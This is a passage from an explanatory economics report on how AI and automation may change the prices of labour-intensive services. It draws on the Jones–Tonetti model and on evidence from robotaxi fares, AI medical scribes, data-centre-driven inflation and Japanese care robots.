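*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the whole American economy. In its model, output requires many tasks, each done by a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can make up for too little of one task with more of another. The paper sets σ at 0.3. At zero, producers couldn't make up for a shortage at all, as in the cost formula above, where every customer needs a fixed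 amount of work.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs. Output then grows by the factor

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so an unlimited supply of free software would raise output by less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3, and by 2 percent with σ at 0.5. Infinitely productive machines for cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by about 18 percent. A later essay by Jones gives a similar figure, 19 percent, for cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay.

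These results depend on σ being well below one. With σ at 0.75, the 18 percent becomes more than 200 percent. The best evidence for a low σ is that the share of business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. If producers could easily substitute computing for other tasks, that share should have risen.

Jones and Tonetti used official data for American private business from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries, some over shorter periods. No official series records which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. In retail trade, the closest of the five industries to a labour-intensive service,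 they do about half.

Jones and Tonetti used this to work out how fast people and machines improved. In private business, labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. But when machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at their work. They calculate that this effect alone accounts for slightly more than all of that growth. Machines must therefore have produced nearly all the growth in total factor productivity, which required them to improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

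| Sector | Remaining labour tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last column shows the results of a thought experiment by Jones and Tonetti, in which machines improve as fast as they actually did but perform only the tasks they already performed in 1950, or in 1987 for the last four industries. Without new tasks, almost all productivity growth in private business disappears. Better machines were valuable mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them, which is also why *a* matters more than *m* in the cost formula once *m* is low.

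The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the lead needed to fit the data would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and become negative in software. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and say they will repeat it. The direction of the result is plausible, but the 3.6-point figure is not reliable enough to base a forecast on.

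The pace of automation is still a useful rough benchmark for *a*. Pay takes 12 years to rise by a fifth. If a service automated 1.7 percent of its remaining work each year over that period, it would automate 19 percent in total, and its cost would end up 2 percent higher than today. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, it would automate 40 percent and become 11 percent cheaper. The automation percentages are shares of tasks, which may not match shares of hours, and a stagnant service has presumably automated more slowly than average.

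Even that may be too favourable. In the model, if machines improve smoothly, a firm switches to a machine on the day it becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing and the saving builds up afterwards. Suppose a machine starts at the same cost as the worker, its cost per task falls by 3.6 percent a year and pay grows by 1.5 percent. It then takes about 27 years for the machine to cost a quarter as much as the worker, which is what the $100 example assumes at the forecast date. If the machine's cost falls at the computer industry's 9.5 percent a year, it takes about 13 years. A forecaster who expects many newly automated hours should therefore use a higher *m* for them, unless the technology arrives in a jump, as some AI does when software suddenly learns to do a task for a few cents.

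Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward, letting machines take over research as well as production, so that more automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the past pattern of private business, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that version, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

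In slides from May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) revises growth in the fast case to 13 percent by 2040 but hardly changes the slow case.

### Whether past automation is a good guide to AI

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the arithmetic of weak links. They doubt that human labour will remain the weak link for long.

Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers could grow as fast as companies build data centres. Its parameters come from decades of data, although the most important information about AI may have arrived in the last few years.

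Writing about physical work, the blogger Bayesian Investor argues that earlier machines each did one job, while AI systems now apply what they learn on one task to others. The blogger expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. If hardly any tasks are left for humans, it no longer matters how much those tasks hold back output.

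Some newer models support the critics in principle. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve with data, and automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect even though tasks cannot easily replace one another. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Neither model predicts when robots will work in nurseries, but together they show that bottlenecks guarantee slow change only if they are slow to be automated.

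*Why will all products and services get cheaper, not just some?* (2026), from the think tank RethinkX, argues that humanoid robots can do the human work in services that earlier automation could not reach. The cost formula holds the non-labour part, 1 − *L*, constant, but a nursery's food, furniture and cleaning supplies also take labour to produce, so automation could make them cheaper too. If their real price fell by a fifth, automating half the nursery's hours would cut the cost in the example by 23.5 percent instead of 17.5.

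Real prices cannot all fall, so the headline can be true only of prices relative to people's incomes, or of dollar prices if the central bank allowed them to fall. RethinkX makes exceptions for prime land, status goods and things people value because a person made them, and accepts that regulation and market power can keep prices high. Several of those exceptions apply to care. Parents may want a person to look after their child, and a nursery in an expensive city pays for its land.

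**Limits set by physical work.** Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping someone with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, is often hard for machines, and vice versa. Their examples closely resemble the services whose prices have risen.

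*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives a numerical example in which an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by about 22 percent a year, machines can take over cognitive work after 12 years and physical work after 92. These dates depend on the assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, the 92 years would become 27, and more efficient robot software would shorten the wait further. The example is a good reason to use separate values of *a* for desk work and physical work, but it is a poor guide to when either will be automated.

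Bayesian Investor replies that software is no longer the main obstacle to capable robots and that the rest is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. But Bayesian Investor accepts that dementia care may not be automated, because the economy can grow without it. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where he assumes that machines can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. In his model, machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, but may leave some other work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as writing that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power may go to more valuable uses such as fusion energy. If so, a service could stay labour-intensive long after machines were able to provide it.

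New technology also takes time to spread. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as American industry's main source of power until 1920. Electric light and home computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since a well-known robot race in 2005. These cases are evidence against a general collapse in service prices within five years, but weaker evidence against one within 20. AI that can help install and adapt machines might also shorten the delay.

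### How AI timelines change *a* and *w* together

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates for advanced AI much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an outside estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

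*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many sceptics who have not followed them, alongside others who have shortened their own forecasts. Even when AI can automate office work, that work may not yet have been automated.

Such a forecast affects both *a* and *w*. In care, cleaning or gardening, *a* might rise only a little at first because white-collar work is a small part of the job, but pay could change a great deal. If AI makes the rest of the economy much richer and employers still need people for physical work, the Baumol effect pushes *w* up. If millions of former office workers start looking for physical jobs, *w* could fall. If AI then designs good robots, *a* rises further. The next table applies illustrative values to the same $100 service, with *m* still at 0.3.

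| What happens | *a* | *w* | Cost compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work is automated and pay for physical work rises | 10% | +50% | +27% |
| Office work is automated and its workers compete for physical jobs | 10% | −20% | −17.5% |
| Good robots follow and pay still rises | 70% | +50% | −24% |
| Pay falls to the cost of the machine | any | −70% | −49% |

Advanced AI arrives early in every row, but the change in cost ranges from 25% higher to 50% lower. In the second row, machines do only a tenth of the work, but cheaper labour lowers the cost by as much as automating half the hours did in the original example. The last row follows from Restrepo's result that wages eventually approach the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. From then on, the buyer pays about the same whether a person or a machine does the work. But if computing power has more profitable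 uses, that cost could be high, and wages need not fall.

If a service's pay keeps up with incomes elsewhere, faster growth means it has to automate more of its work to keep its real cost from rising. In Jones's fast case, growth is 7.3 percent a year by 2030, a rate that doubles incomes in ten years. The service would have to automate 59 percent of its hours over those ten years.

The model of Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) predicts that AI will reverse past trends in the medium run and favour occupations that are less educated, lower paid and more male-dominated. That suggests a higher *w* for gardeners and repairers, and perhaps a smaller rise for carers, most of whom are women. Within an occupation, the effect on pay depends on how much of the job machines take over. Jones observes that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, even though software can read scans, because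 they also do other work that the scans make necessary. Uber drivers face the opposite prospect, since a self-driving car does their whole job.

A forecaster should therefore choose *a* and *w* in pairs, as in the table, and give each pair a probability. Treating them as independent would give weight to implausible combinations, such as robots doing nearly all physical work while pay for that work keeps rising at its old rate.

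### Which inputs past prices can supply

Splitting a past price rise into its parts gives the labour share, the growth of pay and the markup. The labour share changes slowly, so a recent figure is enough. Past markups show whether providers usually pass on savings. The large British veterinary groups, for example, did not pass on savings from cheaper medicines. Past pay growth is a fair starting value for *w* over the next few years, but it becomes less reliable as AI takes over more of the work elsewhere in the economy.

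Forecasters cannot estimate *a* or *m* from past prices. Slow productivity growth shows that providers found few ways to save hours with the machines they had, but it is equally consistent with AI saving no hours in the future and with AI saving half. Robots that have not yet been sold have no price history. Forecasters have to get both numbers from places that already use the technology, trials that count the hours saved, and the prices suppliers charge.

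The gaps are in inputs that strongly affect the forecast. With half the hours automated in the $100 example, an error of ten percentage points in *a* changes the forecast cost by $6.30. The same error in *w* or *m* changes it by $3.50, and the same error in the labour share changes it by $2.50.

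## Comparing the calculation with prices where AI is already in use

The cost formula gives the largest saving that buyers could receive from automation. In services that already use AI, buyers have so far received little of that saving. Robotaxis have no driver to pay, yet the largest American operator charges more than Uber. Software that writes doctors' notes saves time but seems to have made medical bills larger. The most encouraging evidence comes from a government study of whole industries, though its results may have little to do with AI.

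### Price growth in industries that use more AI

In the Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared 61 private American industries. They used a Census survey to find the quarter of sectors that used the most AI. They then tested whether price growth in 2022 and 2023, which they treat as the AI period, changed differently in those sectors than in the others.

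| Average growth in output prices | 1997–2021 | 2022–23 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries using the most AI | 1.2% a year | 2.3% a year | +1.1 |
| All other industries | 2.2% a year | 5.6% a year | +3.4 |

The model's estimate of the effect is 2.3 percentage points a year, which is the difference between the two changes. The standard error is 0.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But prices in the industries that used the most AI rose about twice as fast as before. The gap opened because price growth elsewhere increased even more during the worst inflation in four decades.

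The study also splits price growth into input costs and measured productivity. Labour costs added 1.1 points a year less to prices than the comparison with other industries would predict, which looks like a saving on wages. Payments to capital, which include owners' profits, added 1.0 points more, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. All the inputs together explain only about 0.2 points of the gap, and measured productivity accounts for the other 2.1 points.

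About two-fifths of that productivity difference arose because productivity in the other industries went from growing 0.5 percent a year to shrinking 0.4 percent. A lack of AI is very unlikely to have caused that decline. Errors in the price indexes could also have contributed, as in the earlier comparisons of industries.

The dates are also a problem, because ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, when almost half of the AI period was over. When Highfill and Samuels ranked industries by their use of AI in 2018 instead, the estimate was almost the same, at 2.4 points. They treat this as a sign that the result is robust. It could also mean that the same kind of office industry ranks high on both lists, and that its prices would have risen more slowly in 2022 with or without AI. Graduates' pay was 28 percent of sales in the industries using the most AI, compared with 14 percent in the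 others.

The high-use group contains only 11 of the 61 industries, and the study weights small and large industries equally, so the result does not measure AI's effect on the overall price level. Highfill and Samuels say they have not shown causation. The study also does not measure how much AI saved each industry, so a forecaster cannot calculate pass-through from it.

### Robotaxi fares

A taxi ride is a labour-intensive personal service in which a machine can now do the driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to Human Progress. By that ratio, about 98 percent of the driving is automated, though people still clean, charge and repair the cars.

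Obi, an app that compares fares, has tracked prices in San Francisco. The late-2025 averages below come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), and the price changes come from The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. The April figures are the late-2025 averages adjusted by those changes.

| San Francisco | April 2025 | Late 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no driver | $20.40 | $19.69 | −3.6% |
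| Uber, human driver | $15.60 | $17.47 | +12% |
| Lyft, human driver | $14.50 | $15.47 | +7% |
| Tesla, human safety monitor | not yet running | $8.17 | |

Waymo's price premium over Uber shrank from about 31 percent to 13 percent, but nearly three-quarters of the narrowing came from Uber raising its prices. Sherwood News reported that the premium had almost disappeared on longer trips.

Waymo's running costs seem low. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of roughly $1.40 a mile. The median price of a ride with a human driver is $3.25 a mile, according to Quartz, so a robotaxi could in principle charge less than half that and still cover its running costs.

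Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo provides about 500,000 rides a week, so even if it caused only half of the loss, it lost nearly $160 a ride. Most of this money presumably goes on development and expansion rather than running costs, so the loss per ride should shrink as the number of rides grows. But investors who valued the company at $126 billion must expect fares to stay well above running costs for years.

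Waymo's limited number of cars gives it another reason not to cut fares. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo has about 3,600 active cars, each making 20 trips a day, and had been adding at most 300 cars a month. A company that can fill its cars at $20 a ride gains nothing by charging $10 until it has many more cars. Some riders will pay extra for the novelty, according to the survey that Axios describes.

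Cheaper cars and more trips per day would lower the cost further. Waymo's older cars cost $150,000 to $200,000 each, including equipment. If a $175,000 car lasts five years, it adds about $4.80 to the cost of each trip at 20 trips a day, or $2.40 at 40 trips a day, the theoretical maximum according to FutureSearch. The new model's base vehicle costs about $32,000. FutureSearch compares that figure with the full cost of the old car, which exaggerates the saving because the new car still needs Waymo's sensors and computers.

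Robotaxis could also save riders money by forcing Uber and Lyft to charge less. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which uses data from drivers, found that the median price of a human-driven ride in San Francisco was $16.95 in the second quarter of 2024 and the same two years later. But Uber's average price across the country rose 14.2 percent over those two years, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*.

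If San Francisco fares would otherwise have followed Uber's national average, a ride there would have cost $19.36, so riders saved about $2.40. At a fare equal to Waymo's running cost, they would have saved about $12. By this rough estimate of pass-through, riders have received around a fifth of the possible saving.

Even a fifth may be too high, and the true figure could be close to zero. Uber's national average has risen partly because more people choose premium rides. Obi's data show San Francisco fares rising during 2025, perhaps because the app collects quotes, which cover different trips from completed rides. Gridwise warns that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those cities.

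Drivers may have gained more than riders. The platforms' median fee in San Francisco fell from 19.0 percent of the fare to 10.2 percent, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. But in Los Angeles the fee rate hardly fell, and drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

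A model by Daehoon Noh, Tunay Tunca and Yi Xu suggests that platforms would cut their fees. Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) explains that a platform can quickly attract more drivers by taking a smaller commission, while a robotaxi company has to buy cars. In the model, competition can lower fares, but cheaper rides attract more passengers, so people wait longer.

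Robotaxis seem to have attracted extra trips. In YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), riders who started using Waymo cut their Uber trips by 13.8 percent in a year, but people who never used Waymo cut theirs by nearly as much, 13.2 percent. If Waymo takes few passengers from Uber, Uber has little reason to lower its fares. However, the sample contained only 268 Waymo users, and they took far more rides than most people.

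Tesla's average fare of $8.17 was probably a subsidized introductory price rather than evidence that automation makes rides cheap, because Tesla was still paying a person to sit in the car. By spring 2026 the average fare had risen by 41 percent, to about $11.50, though Tesla remained the cheapest option, according to Obi (2026). In Austin, Tesla raised its base fare from $1 to $3.25 in March 2026 while trying to shorten waits for a fleet of about 89 cars. That increased the price of a five-mile trip from $6 to $8.25, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Prices Jump in Austin* (2026). Amazon's Zoox began with free rides in San Francisco, but by August 2026 its rides looked likely to cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

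**Robotaxis in China.** Pony.ai cut the cost of the parts in its self-driving kit by 70 percent and expanded its fleet from 270 cars to more than 1,400, according to its own release, *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. It now earns a profit per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but the company as a whole still loses money, according to Caixin's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026).

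On their best day in Shenzhen, Pony.ai's cars brought in an average of 394 yuan each from 25 rides, or about 16 yuan a ride. Gasgoo's *Has the Robotaxi Math Finally Been Solved?* puts the daily figure at or above what a local driver earns in a day. The money that would have paid a driver therefore covers the car, the remote staff and the first profits. Fares could fall as equipment gets cheaper, but the current figures leave little room for a cut.

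Quartz reports that S&P projects robotaxi rides will eventually cost over 60 percent less. Measured against today's $3.25 a mile, that would put fares below $1.30, which is less than Waymo's estimated running cost. Fares could fall that far only if operating costs dropped and companies passed nearly all of the savings on to riders. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $0.81 a mile for Tesla suggests that costs could fall enough, but Tesla has very few cars running without a monitor.

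### AI note-taking and medical bills

Many American doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. They save a little time. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a study in which scribes cut the time spent on notes by 20 percent, or two minutes per appointment. GAO also reports a developer's claim that software for assigning billing codes saved the emergency departments of a five-hospital group more than $1 million a year.

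Lower costs have not led to lower bills, because of how insurers pay. A doctor assigns each office visit a level according to its complexity or length, and the insurer pays a set fee for that level. Scribes can increase what doctors receive because fuller notes can justify a higher level, the software may suggest codes that a doctor would have left out, and the time saved may allow more appointments (Advisory Board, 2026). In a study at the University of California, San Francisco, doctors who used a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year.

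Suppose an insurer pays $100 for a level 3 visit and $140 for a level 4 visit. An AI scribe saves two minutes of a doctor's time per visit, worth $5, and its fuller notes move one visit in ten from level 3 to level 4. The average cost of a visit falls by $5, but the average bill rises by $4. A price index that follows the fee for each level would show no change.

Several analyses of insurance claims point to higher bills:

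- Trilliant Health, a data company, studied six large health systems that adopted scribes. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that visits shifted towards the higher-paid codes between 2018 and 2024.
- For established patients, the share of visits billed at high intensity rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, according to HLTH (2026). One system billed 80 percent of new patients' visits that way by 2024.
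- Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, linked AI documentation and coding tools to about $2.3 billion of extra hospital spending over three years, according to Skila AI.

None of this shows how much of the increase AI caused. All six of Trilliant's health systems adopted scribes, so comparing them with one another cannot show what would have happened without them. National rules for choosing these billing codes also changed in January 2021, in the middle of the study period. Blue Health Intelligence works for insurers, which have an interest in showing that hospitals bill too much. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are conducting a national study that may give a better answer.

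Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* sets out the view of Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, that the higher codes may reflect more accurate notes. On this view, doctors used to bill for less work than they did. The buyer then pays more for the same visit, though the old bill was too low. According to TechTarget, a separate analysis of maternity care found about $22 million of extra spending linked to a diagnosis for which many of the patients never received treatment. That spending is harder to explain by more accurate notes.

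Patients can benefit in ways that a price index misses. Doctors at Memorial Healthcare System in Florida saw 6 percent more patients a day after adopting AI scribes, according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* (Becker's). That could shorten waiting times, but it increases total spending if the price per visit stays the same. *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* (Healthcare Brew) reports that another provider, Riverside, saw no increase in visits.

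Insurers could recover some of the money by paying less for each level of visit. Until they do, insured patients pay for the higher bills through their premiums, and uninsured patients pay them directly.

### How spending on AI raises other prices

AI also makes some things more expensive, because building it uses chips and electricity that other buyers want. Manuel Abecasis, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated in May 2026 that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation and 0.1 points to core CPI inflation over the past year. Both measures exclude food and energy. He expected AI to add the same amounts over the following 12 months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman*.

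One cause of higher prices is demand from data centres, which has made memory chips more expensive. Goldman's analysts expected computers and most smartphones to cost about 10 percent more in 2026. Another cause is that software companies have raised prices while adding AI features. Microsoft raised the price of its personal Office subscription by 30 percent in January 2025, and Intuit raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45 percent that August. Statisticians recorded these increases without adjusting for the new features, so part of the measured inflation may reflect improvements in the software.

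The core indexes exclude electricity. Consumer electricity prices had risen 4.6 percent in a year, partly because of data centres, and Goldman expected them to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to overall PCE inflation over the next couple of years.

The demand behind these increases was still growing in the autumn. Alphabet alone spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, and Hong reports that most of the money went on servers, networks and data centres. Goldman expects AI to lower inflation later, once it makes many businesses more productive.

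This affects a forecaster's calculation in two places. Higher chip and software prices raise *m*, the cost of the machine for each hour it replaces. The investment bank Stifel, which Lichtenberg also cites, found that 2026 was the first year in 65 when technology goods prices rose faster than wages. An assumption that machines get steadily cheaper relative to workers may therefore be wrong for a year or two. General inflation is also higher, which lowers every real price calculated from it. If AI adds 0.3 points to PCE inflation, the real price of a haircut measured against that index grows 0.3 points a year more slowly, even though its dollar price rises at the same rate as before.

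### What pass-through to assume

The evidence so far covers only a few services, most of which adopted AI recently. It supports a low pass-through for the first years but does not directly measure what happens later. The next table applies this to the earlier $100 service, in which machines replace half of the labor hours while pay rises by 20 percent. Its cost falls to $82.50, compared with $114 without automation.

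| Conditions in the market | Pass-through | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies own the machines and cannot yet meet demand | 0–20% | $108–114 |
| An insurer or government sets the fee | 0% until it revises the fee | $114 |
| Any provider can buy the machine and customers can compare prices | about 75% | $90 |

The 20 percent comes from the generous reading of San Francisco fares. The 75 percent is calculated rather than observed, using the formula for sharing a saving between buyers and providers and the same responses of demand and supply as in the nursery subsidy example. The price in the middle row is based on the assumption that the fee would have kept up with costs. Judging by AI scribes, the total bill could even rise.

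A service can move from the top row to the bottom one. In ride-hailing, the signs would be robotaxis standing idle at busy times, several companies serving the same streets, and fares falling faster than equipment costs. A forecast therefore needs two dates, one for when machines can do the work and another for when there are enough of them to make providers compete on price. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, but its busiest market still doesn't have enough robotaxis to have that effect.

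Prices can also start too low. A forecaster who used Tesla's December 2025 fare as the price of an automated ride would have been almost 30 percent too low by April. A subsidised fare is a poor guide to the cost of automation, so forecasters should wait until a provider covers its running costs before using its prices.

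## Forecasting the price of care for children and older people

No provider yet sells day care or nursing care in which machines do most of the work, so forecasters have no market price to observe, unlike with robotaxis. They have to use the cost formula instead, estimating the automated share from what machines now do in each task. Day care, home care and nursing homes differ in the tasks they involve, who pays and how their prices have moved.

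### Past prices and who pays

| Service in the United States | Period | Real price change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Day care and preschool | 1990–2024 | +1.3% |
| Care at home, as households pay for it | 2005–2025 | +0.3% |
| Care at home, as agencies receive it | 1996–2026 | −0.6% |
| Nursing homes, as households pay for them | 1996–2026 | +1.3% |
| Nursing homes, as the homes receive it | 2003–2026 | +0.3% |

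Day care is the simplest case, because parents pay most of the cost. Its price rose by 263 percent between 1990 and April 2024, while consumer prices rose by 133 percent, according to KPMG figures in My Central Oregon's *Child care costs are outpacing inflation*. Its real price therefore rose by 56 percent. Only 15 percent of eligible children receive federal subsidies, according to Child Care Aware of America's *Child Care Prices Rival Major Household Expenses*. Public money still affects the price. Market Briefs reports an estimate that prices would have risen another 10 percent between mid-2021 and mid-2023 without federal pandemic aid, which has since wound down.

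The newest figures are less alarming than the headlines about them. EconoTimes' *Bank of America Data Put U.S. Child Care at 8%* (2026) reports that an official index of school fees and child care rose by 3.8 percent in the year to September 2026, one percentage point more than rent. Consumer prices overall rose by about 3.7 percent, so the real price hardly changed. The index is also a weak guide to nursery prices, because college tuition makes up more than half of it and day care little more than a quarter, according to the weights in *If the economy feels even worse for you than inflation data says* (Pringle, 2026).

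Care at home is a weak example of services becoming ever more expensive. The price households paid for it rose 74 percent from 2005 to 2025, or about 6 percent after adjusting for general inflation. The real increase in 2024 alone was at least that large, so the real price in 2023 was no higher than in 2005. An index of the prices agencies charge, published on FRED, rose 72.5 percent from December 1996 to January 2026, while consumer prices doubled. That index covers visiting nurses as well as personal carers.

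The price trend for nursing homes depends on who pays. *Nursing homes and adult day services inflation, 1996–2026*, which republishes the consumer index, shows prices rising by 3.9 percent a year, against 2.5 percent for prices in general. The producer index from FRED, which tracks what the homes receive, has risen by 98 percent since December 2003, against 83 percent for consumer prices. The two indexes cover different periods, but they also reflect different payers, and Medicaid, which pays for most long-stay residents, sets its own rates.

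The gap is even wider between groups of nursing home residents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) shows that prices for "all other patients" rose by 45 percent between June 2014 and January 2026. A second Bureau of Labor Statistics index, for privately insured patients, was 4 percent lower in March 2026 than in June 2014, a real fall of about 30 percent. Productivity can hardly explain this gap, since the same staff look after both groups. A forecast of nursing home prices therefore has to specify which payer it covers.

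Folbre (2022) noticed in *Notes on Inflation and Paid Care Services in the U.S* that consumer prices for day care, nursing homes and medical care had moved closely together since 1998, although pay in the three had not. This fits poorly with the simple Baumol effect, in which the price of each service should follow its workers' pay. Folbre asks whether tighter regulation or private equity owners might be responsible, but doesn't test either explanation. Families also find it hard to judge the quality of care before they buy it, which weakens competition in all three.

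### What machines do in each task

Record-keeping and scheduling are the easiest tasks to automate. Software can draft visit notes, fill in daily reports for parents and plan staff rotas. In Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), the economist Andy Cates finds such gains in individual health and care organisations but little evidence of them in national statistics. In home care, better scheduling may matter more than quicker notes because carers spend part of the day travelling between clients.

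Monitoring is easier to automate for some people than for others. A sensor can monitor a sleeping adult, because most of the night nothing happens and a carer can come when something does. A toddler needs someone to step in every few minutes, so a carer has to stay in the room even if a camera can detect trouble. Even in nursing homes, automated monitoring saves only part of the work. In a Japanese government survey cited in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), 32 percent of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often.

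Lifting machines mostly reduce the physical strain on carers, not the hours they work. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers of Japanese nursing homes in January 2020, 86 percent agreed that wearable lifting aids reduced workers' physical burden, such as pain. But a carer still has to wear the device, so hours fall only if one carer can now do a lift that used to take two. Automation of washing is further behind, and only 3 percent of the Japanese homes had a bathing robot in 2017.

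Humanoid robots might eventually do several of these jobs. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends (2024)* describes a nursing robot that does some tasks by itself and others under remote control, and notes that a nursing home is less orderly than a factory and brings robots much closer to people. Remote control still requires human labour, so it adds to the automated share only if one operator can oversee several robots, as Waymo's remote assistants do with dozens of cars.

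Machines that provide company or teaching are harder to assess. Software can drill a four-year-old in letters, but teaching an infant is mostly holding and talking to the child. Some robots talk with nursing home residents, and one small Japanese study found that they eased the burden of night shifts. A 2024 review of care robots, which Eggleston and colleagues cite, found few studies in which technology consistently reduced staff workload. Robots also create work, because somebody has to fix them and help residents use them.

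### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence on what happens when care providers buy robots comes from Japan, where the government has subsidised them since 2015. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About a quarter had at least one robot. Bed sensors and other monitoring devices were the most common type, in 15 percent of homes, followed by lifting aids in 8 percent.

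The economists estimated the effects of robots using differences in the subsidies planned by Japan's prefectures, its regional governments. Some planned to subsidise many robots per nursing home and others none. Directly comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because the homes that bought them were larger and more likely to have a personnel manager. If the subsidy plans were unrelated to local staffing, comparing prefectures reveals how robots affect homes that buy them because of the subsidy.

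By this method, robots increased total staff by 26 percent, care workers by 28 percent and nurses by 39 percent. Managers also became less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the additional workers were on flexible contracts, often part-time, and the number of permanent staff may have fallen slightly. The simple comparison showed a staffing difference of only 3 to 8 percent.

Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) presents this as an increase in employment, but the survey counted workers without recording their hours. Hours probably rose much less than the number of workers. The government fixed the homes' fees, their beds were nearly full and their revenue grew no faster after they bought robots, so they could hardly have paid for a quarter more full-time staff. More likely, two part-time workers often replaced one full-time worker.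 Eggleston and colleagues accept that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may have been neutral.

The effect also seems large for the equipment involved, since the typical subsidy covered half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. Prefectures keen on robots may have helped nursing homes in other ways, although the economists adjusted for subsidies to recruit workers and improve buildings. The direction of the result is more believable than its size.

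Pay was similar in care homes with and without robots. Care workers earned 965 yen an hour on average in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen, so employers had little room to cut pay.

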